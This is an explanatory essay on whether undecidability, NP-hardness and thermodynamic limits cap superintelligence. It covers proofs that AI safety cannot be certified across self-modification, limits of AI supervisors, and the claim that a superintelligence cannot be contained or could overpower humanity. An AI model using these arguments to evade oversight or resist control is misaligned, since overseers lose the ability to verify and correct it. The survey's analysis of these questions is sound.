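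Moser and colleagues write that Theorems 1 and 2 "do not imply that self-improvement cannot occur." The theorems describe the worst case, and a gate that fails on some rewrite may still be right about all the rewrites that a real system proposes. A cautious gate could accept only rewrites that come with a checkable proof of improvement, as in Jürgen Schmidhuber's theoretical Gödel machine. It would miss infinitely many improvements but could still accept infinitely many others.

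In *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) likewise prove that improvement is undecidable in general, and they also construct programs that simulate, evaluate and rewrite themselves. They report that working self-improving systems rely on benchmarks and statistical checks instead of proofs. Many of these systems stop improving after a few rounds, which Zhang and colleagues attribute mainly to unreliable self-assessment and training on AI-generated data. Better feedback or data could fix these problems, but wouldn't help with an undecidable question.

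### Whether safety survives self-modification

A stronger argument that Rice's theorem matters concerns safety. In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) considers a system that is known to be safe and is about to modify itself. He treats self-modification as a rule that turns any program into its next version, and assumes that programs with the same behaviour have next versions with the same behaviour. Whether a program keeps its safety status under this rule is then a semantic property. The property is non-trivial if the rule makes at least one safe program unsafe, and if a program that never outputs anything counts as unsafe both before and after the change. By Rice's theorem, no algorithm can then decide for every program whether its safety status will stay the same.

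Gumbau Mezquita concludes that only a system whose behaviour has stopped changing can have a lasting certificate of safety, and he thinks such a system would no longer be a general intelligence.

He is right that this creates a serious practical problem. Whoever decides whether to allow a change needs to know its effects beforehand, and no general method can predict them. Finite testing doesn't solve the problem. He describes a series of programs in which version t is correct on inputs 0 to t and wrong on every larger input. If the testers start with input 0 and add one more input each round, every version passes all its tests even though it is unsafe. Using a second AI system as a supervisor doesn't provide a general guarantee either. A supervisor that could follow everything the first system does would itself be a program of the kind the theorem covers, and so would any system that could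 supervise it in the same way.

But his conclusion that only an unchanging system can have a lasting certificate doesn't follow. Suppose a program is "safe" if it always gives an answer and the answer is never negative. Let the rule for self-modification add 1 to every output, except that it changes 7 to −1. This rule satisfies the conditions of his theorem, because it makes the program that always outputs 7 unsafe. But a program that always outputs 8 becomes one that always outputs 9, then one that always outputs 10, and so on. Its behaviour changes in every round, and it stays safe forever. His theorem rules out a method that works for all programs, but like Rice's, it doesn't rule out proofs about particular ones.

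Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) proposed a way round the problem in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*. They accept that no program can decide whether an arbitrary AI system is aligned, meaning that its outputs always satisfy a given judge program. They recommend building only systems that always halt. If such a system takes inputs of L bits, a checker can try all 2ᴸ of them. They admit this is possible only in principle. A prompt of 100 characters, at 8 bits each, allows more than 10²⁴⁰ inputs.

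Rice proved in the same 1953 paper that non-trivial properties of a program's set of outputs remain undecidable even for programs that always halt. For example, a program could take a number n, check the first n cases of Fermat's Last Theorem, and output 1 if it finds a counterexample and 0 if it doesn't. It halts on every input, but to know whether it ever outputs 1, you have to know whether Fermat's Last Theorem is true. The exhaustive check works only because Melo and colleagues also fix the length of the input.

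They have two more practical proposals. One is to build systems entirely from parts and operations that provably preserve alignment. The other is to run the judge on every output and replace any it rejects with a harmless default. Either would give a guarantee without an exhaustive search, provided somebody can write a judge program that captures what people want.

Gumbau Mezquita's reply to Melo and colleagues uses a theorem that the Soviet logician Boris Trakhtenbrot published in 1950. Trakhtenbrot proved that no program can decide, for every sentence of first-order logic, whether it is true in all finite structures. A finite structure is a finite collection of objects with relations between them, and first-order logic is the standard logical language for saying that something holds for every object or for at least one.

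The proof again depends on the halting problem. If a Turing machine halts, its run fits on a finite grid, with a row for each step and a column for each square of tape it uses. For any machine, a logician can write a sentence that is true in some finite structure exactly when the machine halts. The negation of that sentence is true in every finite structure exactly when the machine never halts. A program that could always recognise sentences true in every finite structure would therefore solve the halting problem.

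Gumbau Mezquita concludes that a checker can examine any one finite system, but that no algorithm can certify safety across all possible finite hardware. He argues that a self-modifying system needs the wider guarantee because it could change into any of these finite systems. This claim is too strong for a computer with fixed memory, which has only finitely many configurations, so the difficulty is again practical rather than logical. His argument does hold against exhaustively checking a system that can keep adding hardware without limit, but not against building one from proven parts, because a proof that every permitted operation preserves safety covers systems of all sizes. He grants that restricting self-modification to a fixed set of changes can avoid his theorem, though the system would lose some capacity for self-improvement.

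### Limits on guarantees and limits on ability

Rice's theorem limits what anyone can guarantee about programs in general, not what a program can do. Evolution produced human intelligence without verifying any mutation in advance. Gumbau Mezquita says his results don't imply that self-modifying systems are unsafe, only that no algorithm can certify once and for all that they will remain safe.

If anything, the lack of a guarantee about what a program will do makes a highly capable system more worrying. *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016) uses the halting problem to prove that no program can decide, for every program and input, whether running that program on that input would harm people, and concludes that strict containment of a superintelligence is impossible.

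A limit on guarantees can become a limit on ability if developers require a proof of safety for every change, because they will have to forgo some changes that would have been both safe and useful. Rice's theorem doesn't prevent other developers from making those changes without proof, along with others that only look safe, and their systems may become more capable as a result.

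## NP-hardness and the problems that stay hard

Gödel's, Turing's and Rice's theorems hold even for a computer with unlimited time. NP-hardness concerns problems that a program can solve given enough time, but the time needed may grow so fast that the answer arrives too late to be useful.

The standard example is the travelling salesman problem, which is to find the shortest route that visits every city on a list once and returns to the start. For 10 cities there are 181,440 possible round trips, which a computer can compare almost instantly. For 20 cities there are about 6 × 10¹⁶, which would take nearly two years to compare at a billion a second.

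A method from 1962 does much better by discarding routes early. If two partial routes start at home, pass through the same cities in a different order and end in the same place, only the shorter one can be part of the best trip, so the program discards the other. This method solves 20 cities in less than a second, but each added city roughly doubles the time. Computer scientist Lance Fortnow notes in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that the best exact methods still take about 2ⁿ steps for n cities.

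Extra computing power doesn't help much when each added city doubles the running time. A computer a million times faster can handle only about 20 more cities in the same time, because 2²⁰ is about a million. If the time grew with the square of the number of cities instead, the same computer could handle 1,000 times as many.

| Extra computing power | If time doubles with each added item | If time grows as n² |
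|---|---|---|
| 1,000 times | 10 more items | 32 times as many items |
| 1 million times | 20 more items | 1,000 times as many items |
| 1 billion times | 30 more items | 32,000 times as many items |

### P, NP and what remains unproved

P is the class of yes-or-no questions that some program can answer in time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length n, such as n² or n³. NP is the class of yes-or-no questions for which every "yes" has a proof that a program can check that quickly. "Is there a round trip of these cities shorter than 5,000 km?" is in NP, because the trip itself is the proof, and a program can quickly check it by adding up the distances. Every question in P is also in NP, since a program that can quickly find the answer doesn't need a proof. P versus NP is the problem of whether the two classes are the same.

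A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for it would give a fast method for every problem in NP. Researchers prove this by translating one problem into another. Suppose a tourist wants to visit each of n towns once and return to where she began, using only direct buses, which connect only some pairs of towns. Set the distance between two towns to 1 if they have a direct bus and to 2 if they don't. A round trip of total length n then exists exactly when the tourist can make her trip, so a fast method for the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest round trip, would also solve hers. Chains of such translations link tens of thousands of problems, so either all of them have fast methods or none does.

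Most researchers think that P and NP differ, but nobody has proved it. Fortnow, in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (3 December 2026), called P versus NP the biggest open problem in mathematics, now that the Riemann hypothesis has a proof. He believes that the two differ, and doesn't expect to live to see a proof from people or machines. Aaronson, in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), puts the probability that they differ at 96 per cent but won't guess when a proof might come.

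In *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (Computational Complexity, 2026), Fortnow's co-author Bill Gasarch gives two reasons for the common belief that NP-hard problems have no fast method. The first is that many people have looked for one and failed. The second, which he finds more persuasive, is that a fast method for one NP-hard problem would solve everything in NP. The record of failed attempts now looks like weaker evidence, because a related conjecture collapsed in October 2026 after 27 years.

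That conjecture, the exponential time hypothesis, was about a problem called 3-SAT. The input is a list of conditions, each offering three options, such as "x is true, or y is false, or z is true". The task is to find out whether the n variables can be set to true or false so that every condition is met. According to the hypothesis, every method needs at least 2ᶜⁿ steps in the worst case, for some fixed c greater than 0. OpenAI refuted this with a method whose exponent grows more slowly than n, and Anthropic published its own refutation, found by a version of Claude, in *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026). The running time still grows faster than any fixed power of n. Fortnow adds that the method doesn't improve on existing ones for the travelling salesman problem, because translating that problem into 3-SAT creates too many variables.

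Leslie Valiant's algebraic version of P versus NP, known as VP versus VNP, is no longer open. It concerns the determinant and the permanent, two calculations on a square grid of numbers. For a grid with a and b in the top row and c and d in the bottom row, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. On larger grids, both calculations use the products formed by every way of choosing one number from each row and column. The permanent adds all the products, while the determinant subtracts half of them. This difference allows a shortcut that computes the determinant of an n-by-n grid in about n³ steps. Valiant conjectured in 1979 that no method using only additions and multiplications could compute the permanent in a number of steps that grows like a fixed power of n.

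Anthropic and OpenAI both published computer-checked proofs of Valiant's conjecture on 23 November 2026. In Anthropic's stronger version, the number of operations must grow at least as fast as 2 to the power c(log n)^(4/3), for some fixed c greater than 0. This bound grows faster than any fixed power of n but far slower than the roughly 2ⁿ operations that the best known method uses.

The result does not imply that P and NP differ. A real program can also examine a number's binary digits and choose its next step accordingly, and Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) that methods limited to addition and multiplication could be much weaker. Computing a permanent is as hard as counting all the solutions to an NP problem, which might stay hard even if finding one solution were easy. Gil (2026) therefore goes slightly too far in writing, in *What VP ≠ VNP Means (In 3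 Minutes)*, that P can now equal NP only if some trick with binary digits makes permanents easy to compute.

A solution to P versus NP might not change much in practice. Fortnow points out that P could equal NP through a method too slow to use. P and NP could also differ while existing software handles practical problems well. This second possibility matters most for the argument about superintelligence.

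### From hard problems to small advantages

The writer Ramez Naam argued that AI will not shoot up to superintelligence, because most real problems become disproportionately harder as they grow. His examples include the travelling salesman, quantum simulation and some kinds of protein folding. Nathan Myhrvold, formerly Microsoft's chief technology officer, argued that some mathematical problems will always be too hard for computers, so people who can make progress on them will never lack work. In *Complexity no Bar to AI*, the essayist Gwern supplies the missing steps:

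1. Most tasks that an intelligent agent has to solve are NP-hard or harder.
2. Such tasks are solvable only at small sizes.
3. The best agent can therefore solve only slightly larger cases than its rivals.
4. Solving slightly larger cases brings only slightly greater rewards.
5. Slightly greater rewards have only small long-term consequences.
6. AI systems will therefore have only small consequences, even when added together.

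Gwern considers the reasoning valid but every premise questionable or false. He also notes that chess and Go, which Myhrvold cites as examples of machine success, undercut Myhrvold's argument. Generalized to boards of any size, both games are at least as hard as anything in NP, yet machines play them far better than people do.

The argument also needs a reason why the barrier would keep machines close to the human level. Gwern quotes Aaronson's reply that P ≠ NP would limit all classical digital computation, and plausibly human brains too. Aaronson argues that robots wouldn't have to solve every NP problem quickly to defeat humanity, because "they'd merely need to be smarter than us". People rely on imperfect rules of thumb, and a machine could have better ones.

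### When NP-hard problems are easy

NP-hardness describes a problem's worst cases, and the cases that come up in practice may be much easier. Researchers have found the exact shortest tour of 85,900 points in a problem from chip design. If their method had taken 2⁸⁵⁹⁰⁰ steps, the number of steps would have been almost 26,000 digits long.

The program that did this doesn't check most of the tours. It starts with an easier version of the problem, in which the salesman may use fractions of a road, such as half of one road and half of another. The best fractional answer can't be longer than the shortest real tour, so its length is a lower bound on that tour's length. The program then adds rules that every real tour satisfies, which push the bound up. Once the bound equals the length of a tour the program has already found, that tour must be the shortest. In the worst case this can take an enormous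 amount of time, but on many real maps it doesn't.

Programs for satisfiability problems such as 3-SAT also do far better in practice than in the worst case. Gwern cites a satellite-planning problem that becomes a formula with nearly 20 million variables and 70 million conditions. A solver found a plan in 14.5 seconds without undoing any guesses. Companies routinely use such solvers to check software and hardware.

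When the exact answer takes too long to compute, an approximate one is often good enough. By 2007 researchers had found a tour of 1,904,711 cities around the world that was at most 0.0474 per cent longer than the shortest possible one. They could tell this without knowing the shortest tour, by comparing their tour with a lower bound on its length.

Some NP-hard problems stay hard even when an approximate answer is enough. Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (Fortnow, 2026) describes a proof of the unique games conjecture, one of the results OpenAI released in October 2026. The proof implies a limit on Max-Cut, the problem of dividing a network into two groups with as many links as possible between them. A fast method from the 1990s always gets at least 87.8 per cent of the best possible number of links, and guaranteeing any more than that is NP-hard, though this is again a worst-case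 result.

Random choices can also save time. In 1999 Uwe Schöning published a simple method for 3-SAT. It starts with a random guess, picks a condition that the guess fails, and switches one of that condition's three variables at random. If it hasn't found a solution after 3n switches, where n is the number of variables, it starts again with a new guess. If there is a solution, the method needs about (4/3)ⁿ attempts on average. For 100 variables that is about 3 × 10¹² attempts, against 10³⁰ possible choices of true and false. The growth is still exponential, but a million times more computing power adds about 48 variables to the problems it can solve, compared with 20 when trying every choice.

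Specialised methods can be faster because they handle fewer cases. Any method that sorts n items only by comparing pairs needs about n log n comparisons in the worst case. A teacher sorting exam marks from 0 to 100 can count how many pupils got each mark, which takes about n steps. Similarly, satisfiability is in P if every condition has only two options.

It is sometimes easier to change a problem than to solve it. Robots have difficulty recognising their surroundings, but Gwern suggests that a warehouse owner can put barcodes on the floor for a robot to use in working out where it is. The warehouse then doesn't need a solution to the general problem of robot vision, which remains just as hard.

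These workarounds don't always work, but they work often enough that the NP-hardness of a task's general form is a poor guide to how well a machine will do the task.

### Slightly better problem-solvers

The claim that even the best agent can handle only slightly larger cases is strongest when solving time doubles with each added item and an approximate answer is unacceptable. A millionfold speedup then adds about 20 items, which doubles a limit of 20 but raises a limit of 2,000 by only 1%.

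The claim fails for most other tasks. Complexity theorists deliberately ignore constant factors, such as the difference between 5n² and 5,000n² steps. One agent can therefore be thousands of times faster than another, even if the difficulty grows at the same rate for both. Careful programming and specialised chips often produce gains of this size, and an agent can also use more computers, as far as hardware and energy allow.

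A small advantage in ability can produce a large advantage in results. Gwern compares the chess champion Magnus Carlsen, whose highest rating was about 2882, with Komodo, a leading chess program in 2016, rated 3358. The rating formula gives Komodo an expected score of 94 per cent in each game. If that were its chance of winning each game, it would win 99.8 per cent of five-game matches. A shipping company with a profit margin of only a few per cent can gain a great deal by removing the last 1 or 2 per cent of waste from its routes.

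Small advantages also accumulate. An investor who earns one percentage point more than a rival each year will have about twice as much money after 70 years. Naam argues separately that each generation of AI will have more difficulty designing the next, but the premise that small rewards have small long-term consequences leaves out compounding.

AI systems could also have large effects without being better than people at any hard problem. A human Go champion needs years of training, but a company can copy a trained program to another computer in minutes. Millions of copies of a system with ordinary human ability would change the economy even if none could solve a larger travelling salesman problem than a person can.

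### Proteins and prime factors

Protein folding turned out to be a poor example for Naam. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and biologists want to predict the shape from the sequence. In 1998 Bonnie Berger and Tom Leighton proved that a simplified version of this problem is NP-hard. In their model, each link in the chain sits on a point of a cubic grid and either repels water or doesn't, and the task is to find the fold with the most contacts between water-repelling links. In 2020 DeepMind's AI system AlphaFold 2 predicted most of the structures in a blind test about as accurately as laboratory experiments. Anyone who had used the 1998 proof as a forecast would have expected progress to stop at short chains.

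The NP-hardness theorem covers every possible sequence, so AlphaFold 2 did not refute it. Some sequences have a best fold that is extremely hard to find, but a protein with such a sequence would rarely reach that fold itself, so it would be of little use to a living cell. Evolution has mostly kept sequences that fold quickly and reliably, and AlphaFold 2 learned the patterns in them from more than 100,000 known structures. It does worse on proteins with few known relatives.

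Nobody has shown that factoring large numbers into primes is NP-hard, and most researchers doubt that it is. For a question such as "does this number have a factor between 1 and 1,000?", the full list of prime factors is a quick proof of the answer, whether yes or no. If an NP-hard question had quick proofs for both answers, every question in NP would have them too, which most researchers consider unlikely.

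RSA encryption relies on the difficulty of factoring. Researchers factored a 768-bit RSA challenge number in 2009 and an 829-bit one in 2020. Both times they used the same general method, the number field sieve, but by 2020 they had better software and faster processors.

By the standard estimate for this method, factoring an 829-bit number takes about six times as much work as factoring a 768-bit one. By trying every possible divisor, the 829-bit number would take about 1.5 billion times as much work as the 768-bit one. Good engineering extended what people could factor, even though factoring stayed in the same complexity class. But a 2,048-bit key would take more than 200 billion times as much work as an 829-bit one, so engineering of this kind won't be enough to break it.

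### Whether human-level AI is too hard to learn

A more ambitious argument applies complexity theory to the task of building AI. In *Reclaiming AI as a theoretical tool for cognitive science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) say they have formally proved that creating systems with human-like or human-level cognition is computationally intractable. They conclude that any AI systems built in the near future are "at best decoys".

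They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who works under ideal conditions and wants to learn human behaviour from examples. Each example pairs a situation with what a person did in it. Her task, which they call AI-by-Learning, is to find a program A, no longer than a given length K, that meets this condition:

> Pr[A(s) ∈ Bₛ] ≥ |Bₛ|/|B| + ε(n)

Here s is a situation drawn at random, n is its size, B is the set of possible behaviours, and Bₛ is the set of behaviours that would be human-like in that situation. Random guessing succeeds with probability |Bₛ|/|B|. If 2 of 8 possible behaviours are human-like, for example, guessing succeeds a quarter of the time. A only has to beat that rate by a small margin, ε(n), which may shrink as n grows, but no faster than some fixed power of 1/n. Dr Ingenia's search may also fail sometimes, as long as its probability of success meets the same limit on how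 fast it shrinks.

The result seems striking because this looks like a very low standard. The proof uses another problem, Perfect-vs-Chance, that earlier work had shown to be intractable. The input is a length k and a source of examples, each a string of bits x with a label y that is 0 or 1. Either some efficient program of length at most k always predicts the label correctly, or no program that short does noticeably better than tossing a coin, and the task is to find out which.

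Suppose Dr Ingenia had a fast method for AI-by-Learning. She could run it on the examples, treating each x as a situation and each y as the behaviour. If a perfect short program existed, her method would have a reasonable chance of finding a short program that beat chance, and she could confirm this on fresh examples. If none existed, every short program would fail that test. Repeating this a few times would therefore solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly, which contradicts its intractability.

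Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, found the mistake in the step from human behaviour to arbitrary labels. Perfect-vs-Chance allows any source of examples that a program can generate quickly, including sources designed to be unlearnable. Human behaviour is one source with a lot of structure. For example, a person playing chess nearly always makes legal moves. A method could learn human behaviour well and still fail on the sources designed to be unlearnable, so it wouldn't have to solve Perfect-vs-Chance.

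The same proof would also rule out things that machines already do. The mathematics stays the same if human behaviour is replaced with the labels in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, so the proof would imply that no system could learn to classify those photographs. Neural networks have done this well since 2012. Guerzhoy gives an even simpler example in which the proof would make it intractable to learn whether an image's average brightness is above or below 128 on a scale from 0 to 255.

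The proof does establish that no fast method can learn from every source of examples, which researchers have known since the 1980s. To repair the proof, van Rooij and colleagues would need a mathematical description of human behaviour and a proof that this particular behaviour is hard to learn. They would also have to account for the built-in tendencies of learning systems, which suit some data better than others. Networks for image recognition, for instance, suit the structure of natural images.

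A defender might point out that people can carry out calculations that are hard to reverse, such as those used in cryptography, and that nobody could learn to do these from inputs and outputs alone. But people usually do such calculations on paper, and Guerzhoy replies that the written steps could make the method much easier to learn. If the training data also included a program for the calculation, very little would be left to work out.

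Guerzhoy doesn't claim to have shown that learning human-level intelligence is feasible. The existence of human brains doesn't prove it either, because evolution took hundreds of millions of years and didn't work from recordings of human behaviour. But a superintelligence wouldn't need to imitate people closely. The Claude model that refuted the exponential time hypothesis did mathematics that no person had managed, whether or not its reasoning resembled a mathematician's.

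### What stays out of reach

Some of Naam's and Myhrvold's case survives these objections. Any intelligence that insists on exact answers will probably fail on large problems without useful structure. A plan with 30 yes-or-no decisions has about a billion versions, and each further decision doubles the number. If there are enough decisions and they interact irregularly enough, nobody will ever find the best version and prove it is the best. A superintelligence would have to settle for a good plan, as people do.

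Exact long-range prediction is also out of reach, mainly because of chaos rather than NP-hardness. Small measurement errors grow over time, and no amount of intelligence would make up for the missing measurements. If the errors in a weather forecast doubled every two days, measurements a million times more accurate would extend the forecast by about 40 days, because a million is about 20 doublings. The gain would be smaller in the real atmosphere, where small errors grow faster than large ones.

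Well-designed encryption is hard to break even in typical cases, as far as anyone knows. Fortnow argued in *Respect the P v NP Problem* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that AI was already providing most of the benefits people had hoped for from P = NP while leaving encryption intact. A computer that tested 10¹⁸ keys a second would need about 10 trillion years to try every 128-bit key. But spies rarely try every key when they can steal one or find a flaw in the software, and a superintelligence could do the same.

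## Landauer's principle and the speed of computation

Physics also limits computers, because they use power and give off heat when they calculate. *Landauer Principle and Thermodynamics of Computation* (Chattopadhyay, Misra and colleagues, 2025) says that John von Neumann asked in 1948 whether a computer has to release heat. Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, answered in 1961 that it does whenever it erases information, and he calculated the minimum heat released.

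Erasing one bit of information releases at least kT ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin), T is the temperature of the surroundings in kelvin, and ln 2 is about 0.693. At 300 K (27 °C), this Landauer limit is 2.87 × 10⁻²¹ joules.

### Why erasing a bit releases heat

The limit follows from the second law of thermodynamics, under which total entropy does not decrease on average. Entropy measures how many states a system could be in, and for W equally likely states it is k ln W. A bit equally likely to be 0 or 1 therefore has an entropy of k ln 2. Resetting it to 0 leaves one possible state, so its entropy falls to k ln 1, which is zero. The surroundings must gain at least as much entropy as the bit loses. Heat Q adds entropy Q/T to surroundings at temperature T, so Q must be at least kT ln 2.

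The first experiment to confirm this used a glass bead two thousandths of a millimetre across, floating in water. Bérut, Petrosyan and Ciliberto (2015), in *Information and thermodynamics*, describe how a laser held the bead in one of two neighbouring traps, which stood for 0 and 1. To erase the bit, they lowered the barrier between the traps, moved the water to push the bead towards 0, and raised the barrier again. They used the same procedure whichever trap the bead started in, and repeated it a few hundred times at each setting. Fast erasures released more heat than the limit, but the average heat fell to the limit as the erasures got slower.

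The bead ended up in the correct trap at most about 95 per cent of the time. An erasure that sometimes fails has a lower minimum energy, about 71 per cent of kT ln 2 at 95 per cent reliability, so the comparison has to allow for failures.

In *Experimental verification of Landauer's principle in erasure of nanomagnetic memory bits*, Hong, Lambson and Dhuey (2014) tested the principle on tiny magnets, which are closer to real computer memory. Their result agreed with the limit to within two standard deviations. *Physical Foundations of Landauer's Principle* (2019) reports a test on a single atom, and *Work as a function of protocol duration for the efficient erasure* (2026) cites tests on superconducting circuits and levitated particles.

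### From heat to speed

Landauer's formula doesn't include time, so it sets a speed limit only for a given power supply and temperature. A data centre that uses 1 gigawatt, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor, can erase at most 3.5 × 10²⁹ bits a second at 300 K. A human brain uses about 20 watts at 310 K, so it can erase at most 7 × 10²¹ bits a second. The data centre's limit is about 50 million times higher because it uses 50 million times the power.

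To compare a real chip with the limit, you need to know how much energy it uses per operation and how many bits each operation erases. NVIDIA's data sheet for its Rubin chip gives a peak rate of 3.5 × 10¹⁶ additions or multiplications a second on 4-bit numbers. For one version of the system, the company assumes each chip uses 1,800 watts. Dividing the power by the rate gives 5.1 × 10⁻¹⁴ joules per operation, which is 18 million times the Landauer limit for erasing a single bit.

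The number of bits erased is harder to determine. An AND gate outputs 1 only if both its inputs are 1, so an output of 0 could have come from three different pairs of inputs. If the inputs are random, the gate loses about 1.2 bits on average. A multiplication needs many such gates. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, estimate that a very lean circuit for multiplying two 4-bit numbers has about 300 transistors, of which about 30 switch in each operation. With the control circuits that a practical chip needs, they allow for up to 3,000. If every switch erases one bit, the gap changes as follows:

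| Bits erased per operation | Least possible energy (joules) | Rubin's energy use compared with the least possible |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ | 18 million times |
| 30 | 8.6 × 10⁻²⁰ | 600,000 times |
| 300 | 8.6 × 10⁻¹⁹ | 60,000 times |
| 3,000 | 8.6 × 10⁻¹⁸ | 6,000 times |

Chattopadhyay and colleagues put the gap for modern computers at a factor of a billion, but any such figure means little unless an operation is defined. The table also understates the chip's energy per operation, because it assumes a peak rate that real programs rarely reach. NVIDIA's rate for a whole 100-megawatt site works out at about 40 per cent more energy per operation.

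### Where conventional silicon stops

Ordinary silicon chips will stop improving well before they reach the Landauer limit. One reason is that heat soon flips a stored bit if the energy barrier protecting it is low. In the experiment by Bérut and colleagues, the bead crossed a barrier of 2.2 kT about once every ten seconds, and a barrier of 8 kT about once every 3,000 seconds. A chip with billions of transistors can't tolerate errors at anything like that rate, so it needs much higher barriers, and it loses the barrier's energy each time a transistor switches. Chips also use energy to charge the wires between transistors, and the capacitance of a centimetre of wire hardly changed between 2007 and 2022.

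Ho and colleagues estimate that silicon chips will reach at most about 4.7 × 10¹⁵ 4-bit operations per joule, though the true ceiling could easily be five times higher or lower. The central estimate is about 240 times Rubin's efficiency. They report that the efficiency of graphics chips has doubled about every 2.7 years. If that continues, chips will reach the ceiling in the late 2040s, after about eight more doublings. A ceiling five times higher or lower would make that date about six years later or earlier.

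The date could easily be later. On 16-bit numbers, Rubin does only about 1.6 times as many operations per joule as NVIDIA's H100 chip of 2022, short of the 2.8 times expected from the trend. Rubin gains much more from using shorter numbers, but they can't get much shorter than 4 bits. *Energy-Efficient Algorithms* (2016) forecast that computers would reach the Landauer limit itself within 15 to 60 years, but it assumed that efficiency would double every 1.57 years, which now looks too fast.

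Energy also wasn't the main cost when Ho and colleagues made their estimate. An H100 sold for about $30,000 in 2023, and running it for five years used about $3,000 of electricity.

### Reversible computing, cold and more power

Landauer's principle sets a minimum energy loss of kT ln 2 for each bit of information erased, but no minimum for computation that erases nothing. For example, a gate can take two bits, a and b, and output a together with a second bit that is 1 exactly when a and b differ. This erases no information, because applying the gate again restores a and b. An experiment in *Physical Foundations of Landauer's Principle* supports the distinction. When the experimenters moved electric charge through a resistor without erasing any information, the energy loss could be far below kT ln 2.

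In 1973 Charles Bennett, also at IBM, showed that a computer can do any calculation in this reversible way:

1. Run the program, and keep a record of whatever each step would otherwise have erased.
2. Copy the answer into blank memory.
3. Run the program backwards, which uses up the record and returns the working memory to its original state.

Only the answer remains, so if the computer later needs that memory, it must use energy to erase the answer but not to erase a record of every step that led to it. For a calculation of 10¹⁵ steps with a 1,000-bit answer, that could mean erasing 1,000 bits instead of 10¹⁵. The method takes about twice as many steps and a lot of memory. At one bit per step, the record would fill 125 terabytes. Bennett later found ways to use less memory by undoing the record in stages, but they take more steps.

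Reversible computers also have to run slowly to save energy. Quanta Magazine (2025) reports that Hannah Earley, a co-founder of Vaire Computing, calculated exactly how their heat falls as they slow down. In an article from FirstPrinciples, she explains that running a chip at half speed cuts its power use to a quarter. Two chips at half speed therefore do the work of one at full speed with half the electricity. This suits AI well because its calculations can be split across many chips, but the extra chips add to the cost of hardware.

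The hardware is at an early stage. Science News' *This experimental computer chip reuses energy* reports that Vaire's Ice River chip, tested in August 2025, used about 30 per cent less energy than a regular chip on the same computation. In eeNews Europe's *Vaire tips reversible resonator circuit to recycle 50% of energy*, Earley said that the company's first test chip had only simple logic, such as adders, and that the second would aim for competitive performance. In April 2026, Peddie's *Vaire Computing bets on reversible chips* still described the company's early chips as a proof of concept. A 30 per cent saving is tiny compared with a factor of thousands or millions, but it shows that a working chip can recover some of its energy.

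Cooling the computer also lowers the limit, but on Earth it saves no energy overall. At 30 K, erasing a bit releases a tenth as much heat as at 300 K. A refrigerator then has to move that heat into surroundings at 300 K, and even an ideal one uses nine joules of work for every joule it removes. The total energy used is exactly what the computer would have needed at 300 K.

A computer in deep space could radiate its heat away without a refrigerator, but a radiator at 30 K gives off a ten-thousandth as much heat per square metre as one at 300 K. At 30 K, the computer could erase ten times as many bits per joule, but only a thousandth as many per second for each square metre of radiator.

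The remaining option is to use more power, which on Earth would eventually warm the planet. The Earth absorbs about 1.2 × 10¹⁷ watts of sunlight. Computers that added 1 per cent to this heat would use about 60 times as much power as humanity does now. They could erase up to 4 × 10³⁵ bits a second, and on a simple estimate they would warm the planet by about 0.6 °C.

### How fast matter can compute

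Quantum mechanics limits the speed of even reversible computers. In 1998 Norman Margolus and Lev Levitin proved that a system takes at least h/4E to change into a state completely distinguishable from its present one, where E is its average energy above the lowest it could have and h is Planck's constant, 6.63 × 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds. The system can therefore make at most 4E/h such changes a second, or about 6 × 10³³ for one joule. The computer must have this energy but doesn't have to use it up.

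Hans Bremermann had proposed a similar limit in 1962. He combined Einstein's E = mc² with quantum mechanics and got a maximum of mc²/h bits a second, or about 1.4 × 10⁵⁰ for each kilogram of computer. Jacob Bekenstein's 1981 bound limits memory. A sphere of radius R that contains energy E can hold at most 4π²RE/(hc ln 2) bits, which is about 1.6 × 10⁴² bits for one kilogram in a one-litre sphere.

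In 2000 the physicist Seth Lloyd used the Margolus–Levitin theorem to calculate the maximum speed of a one-kilogram computer. If all its mass were available as energy for computing, it could perform about 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second, more than 10³⁴ times as many as a Rubin chip. Nobody could build such a computer with known technology. It would contain as much energy as a 21-megaton bomb releases, and its contents would be at hundreds of millions of degrees.

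Signal delay and heat removal limit real computers long before any of these bounds do. Light travels 16 centimetres during one cycle of an H100's clock, and signals in wires are slower. The parts of a large machine must therefore work separately much of the time or wait for each other. A signal would take at least 40 milliseconds to cross a computer the size of the Earth. Signal delay is less of a handicap when computers are compared with the human brain, whose fastest nerve signals travel at about 100 metres a second. Such a signal would need 1.5 milliseconds to cross a brain, and light travels 450 kilometres in that time.

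Heat is the more immediate problem. An H100 can use 700 watts, and its processor has an area of about 8 square centimetres, so cooling it is already difficult. Packing processors into a solid block makes cooling harder, because doubling the block's width, depth and height produces eight times as much heat but only four times the surface area. NVIDIA cools its Rubin racks with liquid. According to Sandia News' *Stretching the thermodynamic limits of HPC efficiency*, heat threatens further progress in dense supercomputers unless engineers turn to reversible computing.

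### From limited operations to limited intelligence

The argument from Landauer's principle to a limit on superintelligence goes roughly like this:

1. Intelligence depends on computation, and computation erases bits.
2. Each erased bit releases at least kT ln 2 of heat.
3. Any computer has a limited supply of power and cooling.
4. It can therefore perform only a limited number of operations a second.
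5. Its intelligence is therefore limited.

This argument improves on the ones from logic because it clearly applies to real machines and gives a numerical limit. Reversible computing weakens the first premise, but the Margolus–Levitin theorem still limits the operations per second of any computer with finite energy.

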